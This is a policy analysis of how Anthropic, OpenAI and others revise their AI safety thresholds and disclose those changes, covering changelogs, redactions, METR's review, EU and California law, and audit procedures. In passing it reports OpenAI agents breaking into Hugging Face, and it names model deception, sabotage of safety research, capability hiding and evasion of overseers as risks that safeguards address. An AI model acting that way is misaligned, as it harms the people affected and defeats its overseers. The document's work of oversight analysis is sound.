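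The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest released model, is dated 9 November. In it, Anthropic said that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing the research staff. The next day, in a second amendment to the prospectus, Anthropic announced "a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this determination on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. It also removed the prospectus's sentence about not having designated any current model.

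Zinner, who compared the documents, points out that both statements can be true, because the card covers one model and the prospectus covers the company's research as a whole. The definition supports this, since a pace of progress can only belong to a series of models. But that also makes a system card a poor place to report on the threshold. Someone who read only the card on 10 November would have thought Anthropic was still below it.

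Two days after the second amendment, Zinner had found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Investors reading the risk factors could find the determination more easily than people who followed the safety policy. Anthropic did say in the amendment that it was still assessing the data and evaluating the implications, and that further reports would follow. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which Anthropic filed on 17 November, gave an expected price of $70 to $78 per share for 825 million shares, which would raise about $58 billion to $64 billion.

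The public record does not show why the wording changed so quickly. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* explains that staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, may ask a company to expand its discussion of risks, but that some revisions reflect new developments or management's own choices. METR's report was one such development. Legal duties may have helped the public here, because a company can be sued for misleading investors but usually faces only criticism for being slow to update a voluntary safety policy.

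Anthropic's commercial incentives are harder to interpret. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and its risk factors as a warning that it will lose to rivals if it does not succeed. The same acceleration that triggers a safety threshold may therefore make the shares more attractive, so readers should not assume that the determination went against Anthropic's commercial interests.

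### Redactions and outside review

METR had unusually deep access. It saw scores for unreleased models, data on training and compute, and internal surveys and forecasts, and it interviewed about fifteen key staff. It then sent Anthropic a report of roughly 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, including much of the reasoning behind the 80 percent estimate and the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose which of them depended on redacted material. It acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to interpret the evidence.

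McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat, he defended them by saying that the material was commercially sensitive and that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster. The second reason is especially strong for this threshold, because wider knowledge of how to accelerate AI research would increase the risk the threshold is meant to control. But withholding that knowledge also serves the company's commercial interest, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the redaction was needed for safety.

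The public still learned about the 1.97 figure and the effect of including unreleased models from METR's outside review. Without it, readers would have had only "less than a factor of 2" from August and a series of estimates in system cards. In May, METR had also criticised Anthropic's reasoning while accepting its conclusion, and in November it judged that the public version of the August report understated the acceleration. A reviewer that sometimes disagrees with the company is more believable when it asks for trust, although Anthropic controlled what METR could see and publish.

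The 10 November determination is harder to check than the measurements METR reviewed. It depends on forecasts, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not share. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not specify which models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. Anthropic could probably have published a predicted index score and a date without revealing how it planned to reach that score. Others could then have checked the prediction when the model appeared.

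### What the determination requires

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop or slow down. Under its policy, the company plans to pursue ambitious research on protecting its systems against the best-resourced attackers, and to keep central logs of all critical AI development so that AI can search them for threats from employees and models. It also plans to test its models' behaviour systematically, try to find ways around its own safeguards, and report on all of this with review by at least one independent outside expert.

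The recommendations for the whole industry are more demanding. A developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic does not promise to meet these standards on its own. Mowshowitz called version 3.0 "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" well before anyone had to apply this part.

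The planned measures also take time to build, and the determination gave no separate early warning that they would soon be needed. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding requirements. It already had a possible indicator in the R&D Automation Index, introduced in September, which grades AI's part in research from no involvement to full autonomy. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* explains that "leads" means completing most of a task from a general instruction under human oversight. The share of work at that level rose from below 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August.

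An alert set at 10 percent on that index would have gone off by August, at least two months before Anthropic announced that it had met the capability threshold. The index is imperfect because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and because AI could lead many tasks without speeding up progress much. But it measures how the company is doing its research now, while the capability index can be updated only after that research produces new models.

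## Documented changes to the criteria and the notice given

Anthropic disclosed in a share prospectus that it had met its AI research threshold, so investors were more likely to see the news than people who followed its safety policy. Companies also have to choose where to announce a change to a criterion, since almost nobody may see the change even if it is public.

### Four grades of notice

A company gives the most notice when it announces a change in a post or summary that ordinary readers will see, and makes clear what it is dropping or loosening. It gives less when it logs the change without highlighting it, for instance by listing it on the last page of a PDF and describing the update as minor in its web summary. If it doesn't list the change anywhere, readers can find it only by comparing the old and new texts. That comparison won't reveal a change in how the company interprets a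 criterion if the wording stays the same.

How much notice a company gives is separate from whether the change is good, since it can announce a bad change or make a sensible one without telling anyone. But notice lets other people argue about the change while the company can still reconsider it. Critics often call a change "quiet", which is fair when the company did not announce it where readers would be expected to look.

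### Changes that companies announced

OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework covered persuasion, the risk that a model could manipulate people on a large scale. On 15 April 2025 the company published a new version without it. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that OpenAI said it would stop testing models for this risk before releasing them. Instead, it would rely on its terms of service to restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and would watch for violations after release.

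OpenAI stated the change openly, and people were arguing about it within a day. One anonymous AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI thought it reasonable, because persuasion is hard to test before release and is a less clear-cut danger than weapons or hacking. Oren Etzioni, the former chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, called it a mistake, given how persuasive models were becoming. Holden Karnofsky had included persuasion in his list of possible tripwires the year before.

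Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as AI systems were "inching up" on them. Even if a company announces that it is dropping a threshold, it may be doing so because a model is about to reach it. To judge whether it is, readers would need the company's latest persuasion results as well as its reasons.

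OpenAI also restated its rule for releasing models in a way that was easy to misread. According to Goldman and Kahn, the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above medium risk, and would now consider releasing high-risk models if it had taken appropriate precautions. But the old score already accounted for safeguards, so a dangerous model with good safeguards could score medium and qualify for release. Under the new rule, the same model keeps its High label, and OpenAI judges whether the safeguards are adequate. The two rules might often lead to the same decision, although the old one required OpenAI to grade the risk that remained after safeguards.

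Anthropic loosened several criteria at once in October 2024. Anthropic (2023) had required level 3 safeguards for any model that succeeded at half of a listed set of tasks testing for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. In the new version, a model with this ability would only prompt further testing and faster preparation. Anthropic said it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threat, and now believed that abilities at that level did not need level 3 safeguards.

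In the same update, Anthropic extended its testing interval from three months to six and dropped the sixfold safety buffer. In the changelog, it explained plainly that testing every three months had left its teams too little time to improve their methods, and that nobody could yet confidently predict how large a buffer should be. The company's post, *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), called the update "significant" but opened with the improvements, so readers had to go to the changelog to learn what Anthropic had given up. That was less notice than OpenAI gave about persuasion, but readers did not have to compare two documents to find the changes. Anthropic also published a post about its thinking when it released version 3.0, the 2026 rewrite that dropped its promise to pause.

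### The promise to define level 4

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic defined AI Safety Levels (ASL) 2 and 3 and promised "to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". It did not define every future level because it expected such definitions to become outdated. In a more detailed passage, it committed to writing the ASL-4 tests before it first trained an ASL-3 model. The company would then always have rules ready for its next model without writing them all at the start.

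The October 2024 version no longer included the promise. Anthropic wrote only that it was "currently working on defining" any thresholds that would require level 4 safeguards. The removal was not among the eleven notable changes described in the changelog.

Anthropic acknowledged the change on 31 March 2025, in the changelog at the end of version 2.1. It wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment, because capabilities do not naturally fall into discrete levels. It would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. On its website, however, Anthropic described version 2.1 as "minor updates". It mentioned the new commitment there but left out the one it replaced.

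Most people learned of the change, if at all, on 22 May 2025, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards. Garrison Lovely reported it in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A company spokesperson told him that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. Lovely later added that Anthropic's website offered a redline, a copy of the policy with its changes marked, which discussed the change. A reader noted that the changelog covered it too.

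The version list on Anthropic's website has a redline for version 2.2 and for every version since 3.1, but none for 2.0 or 2.1. Readers have to compare the documents to see exactly which sentences Anthropic removed in October 2024.

The spokesperson also rejected the suggestion that Anthropic could change its commitments at any time, and pointed to its formal revision process, which ends with a board vote. That process controls who can change the policy but doesn't ensure that readers hear about a particular change.

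Anthropic kept part of its 2023 promise by defining a higher weapons threshold in version 2.1 of its policy, 52 days before it released Opus 4. A model would reach this threshold by helping a team with the skills of new biology PhDs approximate a world-class, state-backed weapons programme. After Lovely's article appeared, the company told him that it had defined capability thresholds for level 4. But the promise also covered detailed warning tests, which the policy still lacked.

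Anthropic dropped the promise in October 2024 without mentioning it in an otherwise detailed changelog, so "quiet" is a fair description. The word only partly fits the March 2025 change, which Anthropic stated clearly in the document but left out of the summary that more people would read.

### Insiders and level 3 security

Anthropic's level 3 security standard specifies which attackers the company must be able to stop from stealing its model weights. In 2023, Anthropic wanted security that would make non-state attackers unlikely to steal the weights and prevent states from stealing them "without significant expense". The summary of the October 2024 version mentions only non-state attackers. Anthropic wrote in the changelog that the revision "clarified which actors are in and out of scope".

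On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the standard again. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very skilled employees working for a government. The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic therefore no longer had to protect the weights against a skilled employee who wanted to sell them, or against a less skilled one helping a foreign government. Eight days later it released Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard.

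On its website, Anthropic called the change "a minor revision, amending a footnote" and stated which insiders it now excluded. It published a redline and gave its reasons in the changelog, which *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) reproduces. The weapons threshold concerns large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards, and Anthropic thought a jailbreak that worked on every kind of request was more likely than theft to lead to this. It added that few employees could steal the weights. For its AI research threshold at the time, the main danger was a model sabotaging work inside the company, which does not require theft.

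These reasons are plausible for a model that has just reached level 3 but weaker for one almost at level 4, and the same standard has to protect every model between the two levels. A government that stole a model capable of doing much of a junior researcher's work could use it to speed up its own AI programme. A thief might also take a model for commercial reasons and then lose control of the copies. How much the change matters depends partly on how many people count as sophisticated insiders, a number Anthropic described only as "relatively small".

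The timing alone is weak grounds for suspicion. If a company releases six notable models a year, about 13 percent of policy changes made at random times would fall in the eight days before a release (6 × 8/365). A stronger reason for suspicion is that Anthropic changed the standard it was about to apply for the first time.

Under the October 2024 policy, Anthropic had to apply level 3 safeguards if it could not show that a model was far enough below the threshold. If those safeguards were not ready, it had to reduce the risk promptly by other means. If Anthropic concluded before 14 May that it could not show this for Opus 4, the stricter standard applied for at least a few days. The public record does not show when it reached that conclusion, or whether its security would have met the stricter standard.

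The change could have an innocent explanation. Karnofsky has written that staff disagreed about whether the standard covered theft by skilled employees with authorised access, and preparing for the release may have forced them to settle the question. Anthropic may also have had temporary protections that met the old standard but cost too much to keep. Outsiders cannot tell whether one of these explanations is right or whether Anthropic lowered a requirement it was about to miss.

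A commenter on the forum copy of Lovely's article from his newsletter, Obsolete, wrote that Anthropic had "quietly weakened its security requirements". Lovely agreed and considered this a more significant retreat than the one he had reported. "Quietly" isn't quite fair, because Anthropic described the change accurately on the page where people would look for it. It is fairer to criticize Anthropic for calling the change "minor", which gave people little reason to read further.

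### Later changes to Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic has revised its AI research threshold twice since it released version 3.0. Readers had pointed out that doubling the rate of progress could mean either that AI systems improved twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive. In April 2026 the company specified that it meant the speed at which AI systems improve. Anthropic wrote on its website that the update did not "significantly change the substance of the policy". It also played down the update's importance in the changelog, but acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold.

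In the July revision, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools doubled the pace of research while other sources of progress dried up, leaving the overall pace unchanged. It reasoned that the trend might continue at that pace instead of accelerating. Anthropic explained the decision in the changelog and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

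The July change excluded a situation that some readers might have counted as crossing the threshold, and Anthropic made the change a week before the cut-off date for evidence in its August risk report. Anthropic still declared the threshold met in November, which is evidence against any suspicion that the company moved the threshold as it came close to meeting it.

Anthropic explained less when it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, writing only that the new text would "better track the threat model of concern". A reader has to open the redline to find out whether Anthropic raised or lowered the threshold.

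### Changes found only by comparing texts

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, noticed another change in the April 2025 Preparedness Framework, which no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (versions trained further for a particular purpose). "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments," he wrote, according to Goldman and Kahn. He added that he was happy overall to see the framework updated, and that OpenAI had not strictly been required to do so.

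The omission matters because further training can make a model more dangerous. Suppose a developer has an alert threshold of 10 tasks out of 20, and its model completes 8. If the model is then trained on thousands of biology papers, it might complete 12. A developer that tested only the original model would not know that the threshold had been crossed.

A developer may still have good reasons not to test every version. If thousands of customers fine-tune a model, nobody can run a full set of tests on each result. The developer could instead have its own staff fine-tune the model as effectively as they can, and treat their result as an estimate of what customers could achieve. Goldman and Kahn report no explanation from OpenAI, so it is unclear whether the company reasoned this way.

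OpenAI made two changes in the same document. It announced that it would stop testing for persuasion, but a former employee had to point out the change concerning fine-tuned models. On this evidence, it is fair to call the second change "quiet", although anyone who compared the two versions could have found it.

Anthropic's policy has also changed in ways that its changelog does not list. In version 2.1, Anthropic promised to publish a new version "before any changes take effect". In version 3.4, it promises to do so "prior to or on its effective date", which allows it to publish a change and apply it on the same day. The difference is small, but it means outsiders are no longer guaranteed any time to object.

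The weapons thresholds once covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the two in version 3.4 name only chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic may have judged that models add little to radiological and nuclear risks. The changelog does not mention the change, though it refers readers to a separate post for the 2026 rewrite.

### New readings of the same text

Anthropic's 2023 policy listed the tasks for testing whether a model could act autonomously. In a later round of tests, the company used different tasks without revising the policy. In October 2024, it disclosed the change and acknowledged that the policy could be read as requiring a revision first. It believed the new tasks measured autonomy better.

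Anthropic disclosed three other shortfalls at the same time. It had finished its latest tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer the policy required. The company judged that none of these shortfalls had posed more than a minimal risk.

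The company deserves credit for publishing these findings on its own website. But it did not announce the switch to different tasks when it happened, so readers of the policy would have assumed that it was still using the listed ones. It disclosed the switch along with the new policy, which made that autonomy threshold a checkpoint that no longer triggered stronger safeguards. As a result, no one had a chance to object to the new tasks while the old threshold was still in force.

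A more serious dispute began in February 2026, when OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it was treating the model as High for cybersecurity and "activating the associated safeguards". It did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards against misalignment for models with high cybersecurity risk. The safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards.

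OpenAI replied that the group had misinterpreted the framework. It said the framework required the extra safeguards only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this in the system card, and it acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the requirement "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

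Even if OpenAI's interpretation was right, the company still had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI told Nolan that, based on proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, the model had not demonstrated this ability. But OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the ability was absent, since an earlier, less capable model already led benchmarks of autonomous work.

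OpenAI therefore applied opposite burdens of proof to the same model. It assumed that the model might have crossed the cybersecurity threshold because the evidence was inconclusive, but that it lacked the autonomy capability because the tests had not demonstrated it. If OpenAI had treated autonomy as it treated cybersecurity, it would probably have needed the extra safeguards even under its own reading.

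It is hard to tell whether OpenAI reinterpreted the rule or only explained its original meaning. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity, so there is no earlier decision to compare. Drafts or internal guidance from 2025 could settle the question if they showed how staff understood the rule before they had a model to release.

It is only partly fair to call this "quiet". OpenAI put its interpretation in the system card, where people interested in the model would look, but they could not read it until the model was released. The Midas Project argues that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. OpenAI was still applying the April 2025 text in October 2026, eight months after calling the wording ambiguous.

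The question came up again in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) reports that some experts questioned whether the company had properly implemented the misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use of its models. The incident shows that the disputed safeguards addressed a real danger, but not which reading of the framework was correct in February.

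### Cases at other companies

Most of these cases come from Anthropic and OpenAI, but their competitors may change their criteria just as often. In February 2025, for example, Google replaced its fixed testing intervals with a promise to test regularly. Comparing the two versions of its framework shows the change, but not how clearly Google pointed it out.

A company with a vague framework has fewer specific promises to revise. xAI lists metrics that it "may utilize", so it could stop using one without revising its framework. Anthropic publishes changelogs and redlines that help people find its changes. Judging companies by their number of documented changes would therefore penalise those that are most specific and open.

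The Midas Project monitors the major developers' safety policies and publishes the changes and violations it finds. Its *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that commitments seem to give way when they conflict with releasing a model. A group that looks for broken commitments will find more of them than of kept ones, so its collection is better evidence of how companies loosen their rules than of how often.

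### The cases compared

The table covers the main cases.

| Change | Timing | Where readers could learn of it | Notice | Is "quiet" fair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops testing for persuasion | April 2025 | OpenAI's public explanation | Announced | No |
| Anthropic loosens its autonomy threshold, testing interval and buffer | October 2024 | Changelog, with reasons | Update announced, details logged | No |
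| Anthropic drops its promise to define level 4 first | Gone in October 2024; acknowledged 52 days before Opus 4 | At first only the two texts; later the changelog | Comparison only, then logged | Yes at first, partly later |
| Anthropic excludes more insiders from level 3 security | 8 days before Opus 4 | Website, changelog and redline | Logged as "minor" | Not quite |
| Anthropic rewords its AI research threshold | April and July 2026, before the November determination | Changelog and redlines | Logged | No |
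| OpenAI drops the requirement to test fine-tuned models | April 2025 | The two texts, and Adler's criticism | Comparison only | Yes |
| Google replaces fixed testing intervals with regular tests | February 2025 | The two texts | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic uses different autonomy tasks | Before October 2024 | Anthropic's later disclosure | Reinterpretation, disclosed afterwards | Yes, at the time |
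| OpenAI requires misalignment safeguards only for models with long-range autonomy | February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex | System card | Disputed reinterpretation, disclosed at release | Partly |

### What leaves no public trace

Several of the most important criteria are unpublished, including most of the cutoff scores that OpenAI treats as signs that a model may have crossed a threshold. If OpenAI raised one of these cutoffs from 50 to 70 percent between two models, both system cards could describe the same test and the same conclusion, and readers would not know that the second model had faced an easier standard.

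Anthropic has kept a more specific list of the weapons-related abilities that concern it. In 2024, it called the list sensitive and said it planned to share it with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum. Those bodies might notice if an item were removed, but the public would not. The company also stopped asking its board to approve tests in advance, because its most accurate tests changed too often. The directors may therefore also not notice when a test changes.

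Changes in elicitation effort are even harder to track. A company can report that it used fine-tuning and gave the model tools without saying how long its engineers spent on the work, so comparing policies would not show that they had spent less time than before.

A report on the model can reveal some of this, if the company publishes one in time. Lovely notes that in spring 2025, Google DeepMind went weeks without publishing a safety report on its flagship model. Goldman and Kahn report that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. How a company defines "frontier" can therefore determine whether outsiders see any test results.

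Companies can also tighten their criteria in ways the public cannot see, by writing harder tests or giving their testers more time. The public record therefore does not reliably show whether a company's standards have risen or fallen overall. Outsiders know that Anthropic used different autonomy tasks in 2024 because the company reviewed its own compliance and published what it found.

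## Revising criteria openly and checking that others do

Developers will keep finding faults in their tests and thresholds, and they should fix them. But outsiders need to be able to tell whether a change fixes a fault or just weakens a commitment. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' commitments had weakened without a clear justification. They argue that observers can't easily tell the difference unless companies publish changelogs with reasons. A changelog is the minimum, though, because even an accurate one can leave readers unable to judge a change's effect.

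### A procedure for changing a criterion

A developer that wants others to trust a revision can follow five steps:

1. State the reason for the change and publish the evidence behind it.
2. Publish the old and new text together, with every difference marked.
3. Score recent models under both versions.
4. Leave time for comment before the next release.
5. Name the people who approved the change, and record any dissent.

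Leaked answers, saturated tests, or new evidence about how an attack would work can justify changing a criterion, but failure to meet it cannot. Anthropic accepts this for the safety goals in its roadmap, promising to "strive to avoid" lowering a goal simply because it could not achieve it.

The third step gives the clearest evidence of whether a change loosens the rule. Suppose the invented developer from earlier replaces its forty simulated break-ins with thirty harder ones. It proposes changing the capability threshold from 32 to 20 and runs both tests on its last three models.

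| Model | Old test (threshold 32 of 40) | New test (proposed threshold 20 of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 23, below | 9, below |
| Second | 33, over | 17, below |
| Third | 37, over | 22, over |

The proposal reclassifies the second model as safe, so it loosens the rule, even if the new test is better. Any threshold from 10 to 17 would classify all three models as before. If the developer still prefers 20, it has to explain why it now considers the second model safe. If the old test's answers have leaked, the developer can publish the old scores with and without the affected tasks.

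A 30-day comment period is practical even for a company that releases six notable models a year, because it has about two months between releases.

Developers should record new interpretations of a policy as they record changes to its wording. Under Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", but the company must publish and log only updates to the policy itself. A numbered public list of interpretations would close that gap.

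A developer may still relax a rule. As Mowshowitz points out, companies that could never make a rule more lenient would never write a strict one. But he wants a much higher bar for changes made in response to a pending event, and thinks companies should sometimes follow a rule they have come to consider foolish, even when doing so hurts them.

Sometimes a developer cannot wait 30 days. Its testers might discover a dangerous ability that no threshold covers, or find a test's answers online a week before testing begins. It should then tighten the rule at once and explain afterwards. Loosening a rule urgently is much harder to justify, because waiting usually only delays a release. One possible exception is a safeguard that is doing harm, such as a filter that stops a hospital from repairing a flaw that attackers are already using.

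In either case, the developer should publish a dated notice within a few days, saying what it changed, why the change could not wait and who approved it. An urgent change that loosens a criterion should also expire after a fixed period, such as 60 days, unless the developer has completed the full procedure by then.

### What the law requires

In the European Union, companies can sign the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. In the Code's first safety commitment, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, signatories agree to create and implement a safety framework and keep it updated. Measure 1.3 requires a changelog for every update, even a minor one, with a version number, a date, and an explanation of how and why the framework changed.

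The Code separately requires a company to reassess its framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined the framework or the company's adherence to it. A serious incident could provide such grounds.

The law firm A&O Shearman notes in *EU Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the final version of the GPAI Code* that companies must also notify the AI Office, the EU's supervisor for these models, of their frameworks. Under Measure 1.4, companies have five business days after confirming a framework or an update to give the AI Office the unredacted text.

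The public gets less information, because companies keep detailed records for at least ten years but publish summaries of their frameworks only when this is needed to reduce risks, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also treats what companies tell the AI Office about future developments as subject to change, so a company that plans to run a particular test next year is not committed to running it.

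The Code has no fines of its own, but the European Commission can fine a company that breaches its duties under the AI Act up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

California's rule is stricter about telling the public when a framework changes. *Senate Bill No. 53*, which became law in September 2025, added *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. A developer that makes a "material modification" must "clearly and conspicuously" publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

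The law does not define "material", so the developer makes the first judgement. A sensible test would be whether the change could alter the decision about any recent model or the next one. The 30-day limit also means a developer could change a threshold on 1 June, release a model on 10 June and not explain the change until 30 June. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for a company with billions in revenue, so the effect on its reputation may matter more.

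New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office announced fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature has since brought the text closer to California's. Developers should still check the final New York wording on material changes and deadlines rather than assume that complying with California's rule is enough.

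Whether these laws reveal a changed test or cut-off score depends largely on where the company wrote it down. If the old test or score was in the company's framework, the change needs a changelog entry in the EU and, if it is material, a published justification in California. If the company wrote only that it runs "suitable evaluations", California's rule on modifications does not clearly apply, because the framework has not changed. The AI Office has a better chance of noticing, since the Code calls for measurable risk tiers and companies also send the Office reports on their models.

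### Separate compliance documents

A company can also write one document for the law and another for the public debate. Anthropic states in a footnote to its Responsible Scaling Policy that it addresses requirements such as California's in "separate compliance frameworks", and OpenAI has its Frontier Governance Framework. If the separate document is the company's legal framework, the fine for breaking its own framework applies to that document, so the company could break a promise in its better-known policy without breaking this part of the law.

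Nathan Calvin of Encode criticised Anthropic for this in an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces on his blog. Calvin called the compliance framework a weaker alternative to the Responsible Scaling Policy and said it contained no binding provisions on internal deployments (the company's own use of its models). California requires a framework to describe how the developer manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. But a developer can describe its approach without promising any limit, so Calvin could be right even if the document complies with the law.

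Dario Amodei, replying to Calvin, defended the separate framework as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz's summary. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of Senate Bill 53 than the one that passed.

The flexibility argument has some force, because a company that faced a fine for every missed goal would probably publish fewer and easier goals. That justifies having a voluntary policy and a separate legal document, but it doesn't justify leaving readers to work out how the two differ. Anthropic and OpenAI could each publish a table that lists every commitment in the voluntary policy beside its legal counterpart, or "none" if there isn't one.

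### Reviewers and watchdogs

Outside reviewers can see material that the public cannot. Anthropic's policy sets unusually detailed terms for reviews of its risk reports. A reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in the company, and the people doing the review must not have close personal relationships with anyone there. The Long-Term Benefit Trust approves the choice of reviewer. The reviewer receives the report with almost no redactions and has 30 days to comment publicly.

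Anthropic must disclose that each redaction exists. The reviewer then says, without revealing the redacted material, whether the redactions are reasonable and whether any relate to its disagreements with the company. The reviewer may also publish concerns about Anthropic's conduct during the review, and METR's published disagreements with Anthropic show why this freedom matters.

These terms have two weaknesses. First, they require a full review only if a report is "significantly redacted" and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its AI research threshold. Second, it is unclear whether the requirement now applies, because Anthropic declared that threshold met in November without naming a model. Anthropic separately plans to seek outside review once the threshold is met, and the Trust can request a review at any time, although Mowshowitz notes that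 it had not done so for the August report.

The other weakness is that the policy doesn't require risk reports to discuss changes in tests or cut-off scores, although each report must discuss noteworthy changes in safeguards and in the safety roadmap since the last one. Reviewers also can't disclose confidential intellectual property, which might include a cut-off. Their contracts should therefore let them disclose that a test or cut-off has changed, even if they can't say how.

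Anthropic also plans to commission a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could catch an unlogged revision but would not judge whether the revision was wise. Such checks are rare elsewhere. Seven of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues graded scored zero for involving internal auditors.

Watchdogs such as the Midas Project and graders such as AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index work from public documents. Stelling and colleagues published quotations and reasoning for all 780 of their scores, so their appendix also records what the frameworks contained in late 2025. METR excerpted the same twelve companies' policies and found that every one provides for updates.

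METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer, also shows how to present a revision, printing the August and November versions in parallel columns. The contents lists alone show that METR added a changelog and a section on risk reports for internal use. Colours mark whether each passage comes from the EU Code, California's law or neither. Real companies could use the same colours to show which of their promises are legal duties.

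### How to audit a framework

Anyone with a few hours can check a company's revisions:

1. Collect every version from the company's website and public web archives, and save dated copies.
2. Compare the wording of each threshold from one version to the next, including definitions and footnotes.
3. Date each change and set it beside the company's model releases. Note when staff first had access to each model, if this is known.
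4. For each threshold, list the tests in every model's system card, with the version, number of tasks, elicitation effort, cut-off and score.
5. List the tests that appear in one card but not the next, along with any explanation.

Software that compares two versions may mark a paragraph as deleted when the company has only moved it. An auditor should search for the passage elsewhere before saying it was removed.

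A dropped test deserves more attention if the last score was close to the cut-off. Suppose a company drops two tests, each with a cut-off of 50 percent, after its last model scored 98 percent on one and 47 percent on the other. The first test was saturated, but the second was about to trigger a response, so the company should explain why it dropped that test and what the next model would have scored on it.

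### Anthropic's weapons threshold, from version 3.0 to version 3.4

Anthropic's chemical and biological thresholds are good practice for checking revisions because the company publishes its old policies and promises to log every change on its website and in the policy's changelog. A copy of the policy page from 1 July 2026 ends with version 3.3, and a later copy adds version 3.4. The entry for version 3.3 is the same in both copies, so the company had not rewritten its explanation of that version.

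The policy has two weapons thresholds. The one for known types of weapons is worded the same in versions 3.0 and 3.4, but the one for novel weapons changed considerably.

| Part of the threshold | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Version 3.4, July 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | More specific |
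| Help from the model | "Significantly help" to make or obtain weapons and deploy them | Replace a scarce, world-leading specialist from design to deployment | Harder to meet |
| Comparison | None stated | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 | Clearer |
| Scale of harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Easier to meet |

Anthropic therefore made the threshold harder to meet in one respect and easier in another. A model that greatly helped a team towards a weapon far worse than COVID-19 would no longer meet it if the team still had to recruit a leading specialist. A model that fully replaced the specialist, but only for a weapon on the scale of COVID-19, would now meet it, though it would not have before.

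In the May 2025 policy, which METR quotes, the higher weapons threshold gave three examples of how a model might help a state programme: designing novel weapons, substantially accelerating existing processes, and dramatically reducing technical barriers. A model that only accelerated a programme would no longer clearly meet the threshold under the 2026 wording. Mowshowitz considers replacing scarce experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that path.

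Anthropic's own planned safeguards for novel weapons and its recommendations for the industry are the same in both versions, so the revision changes only when they apply.

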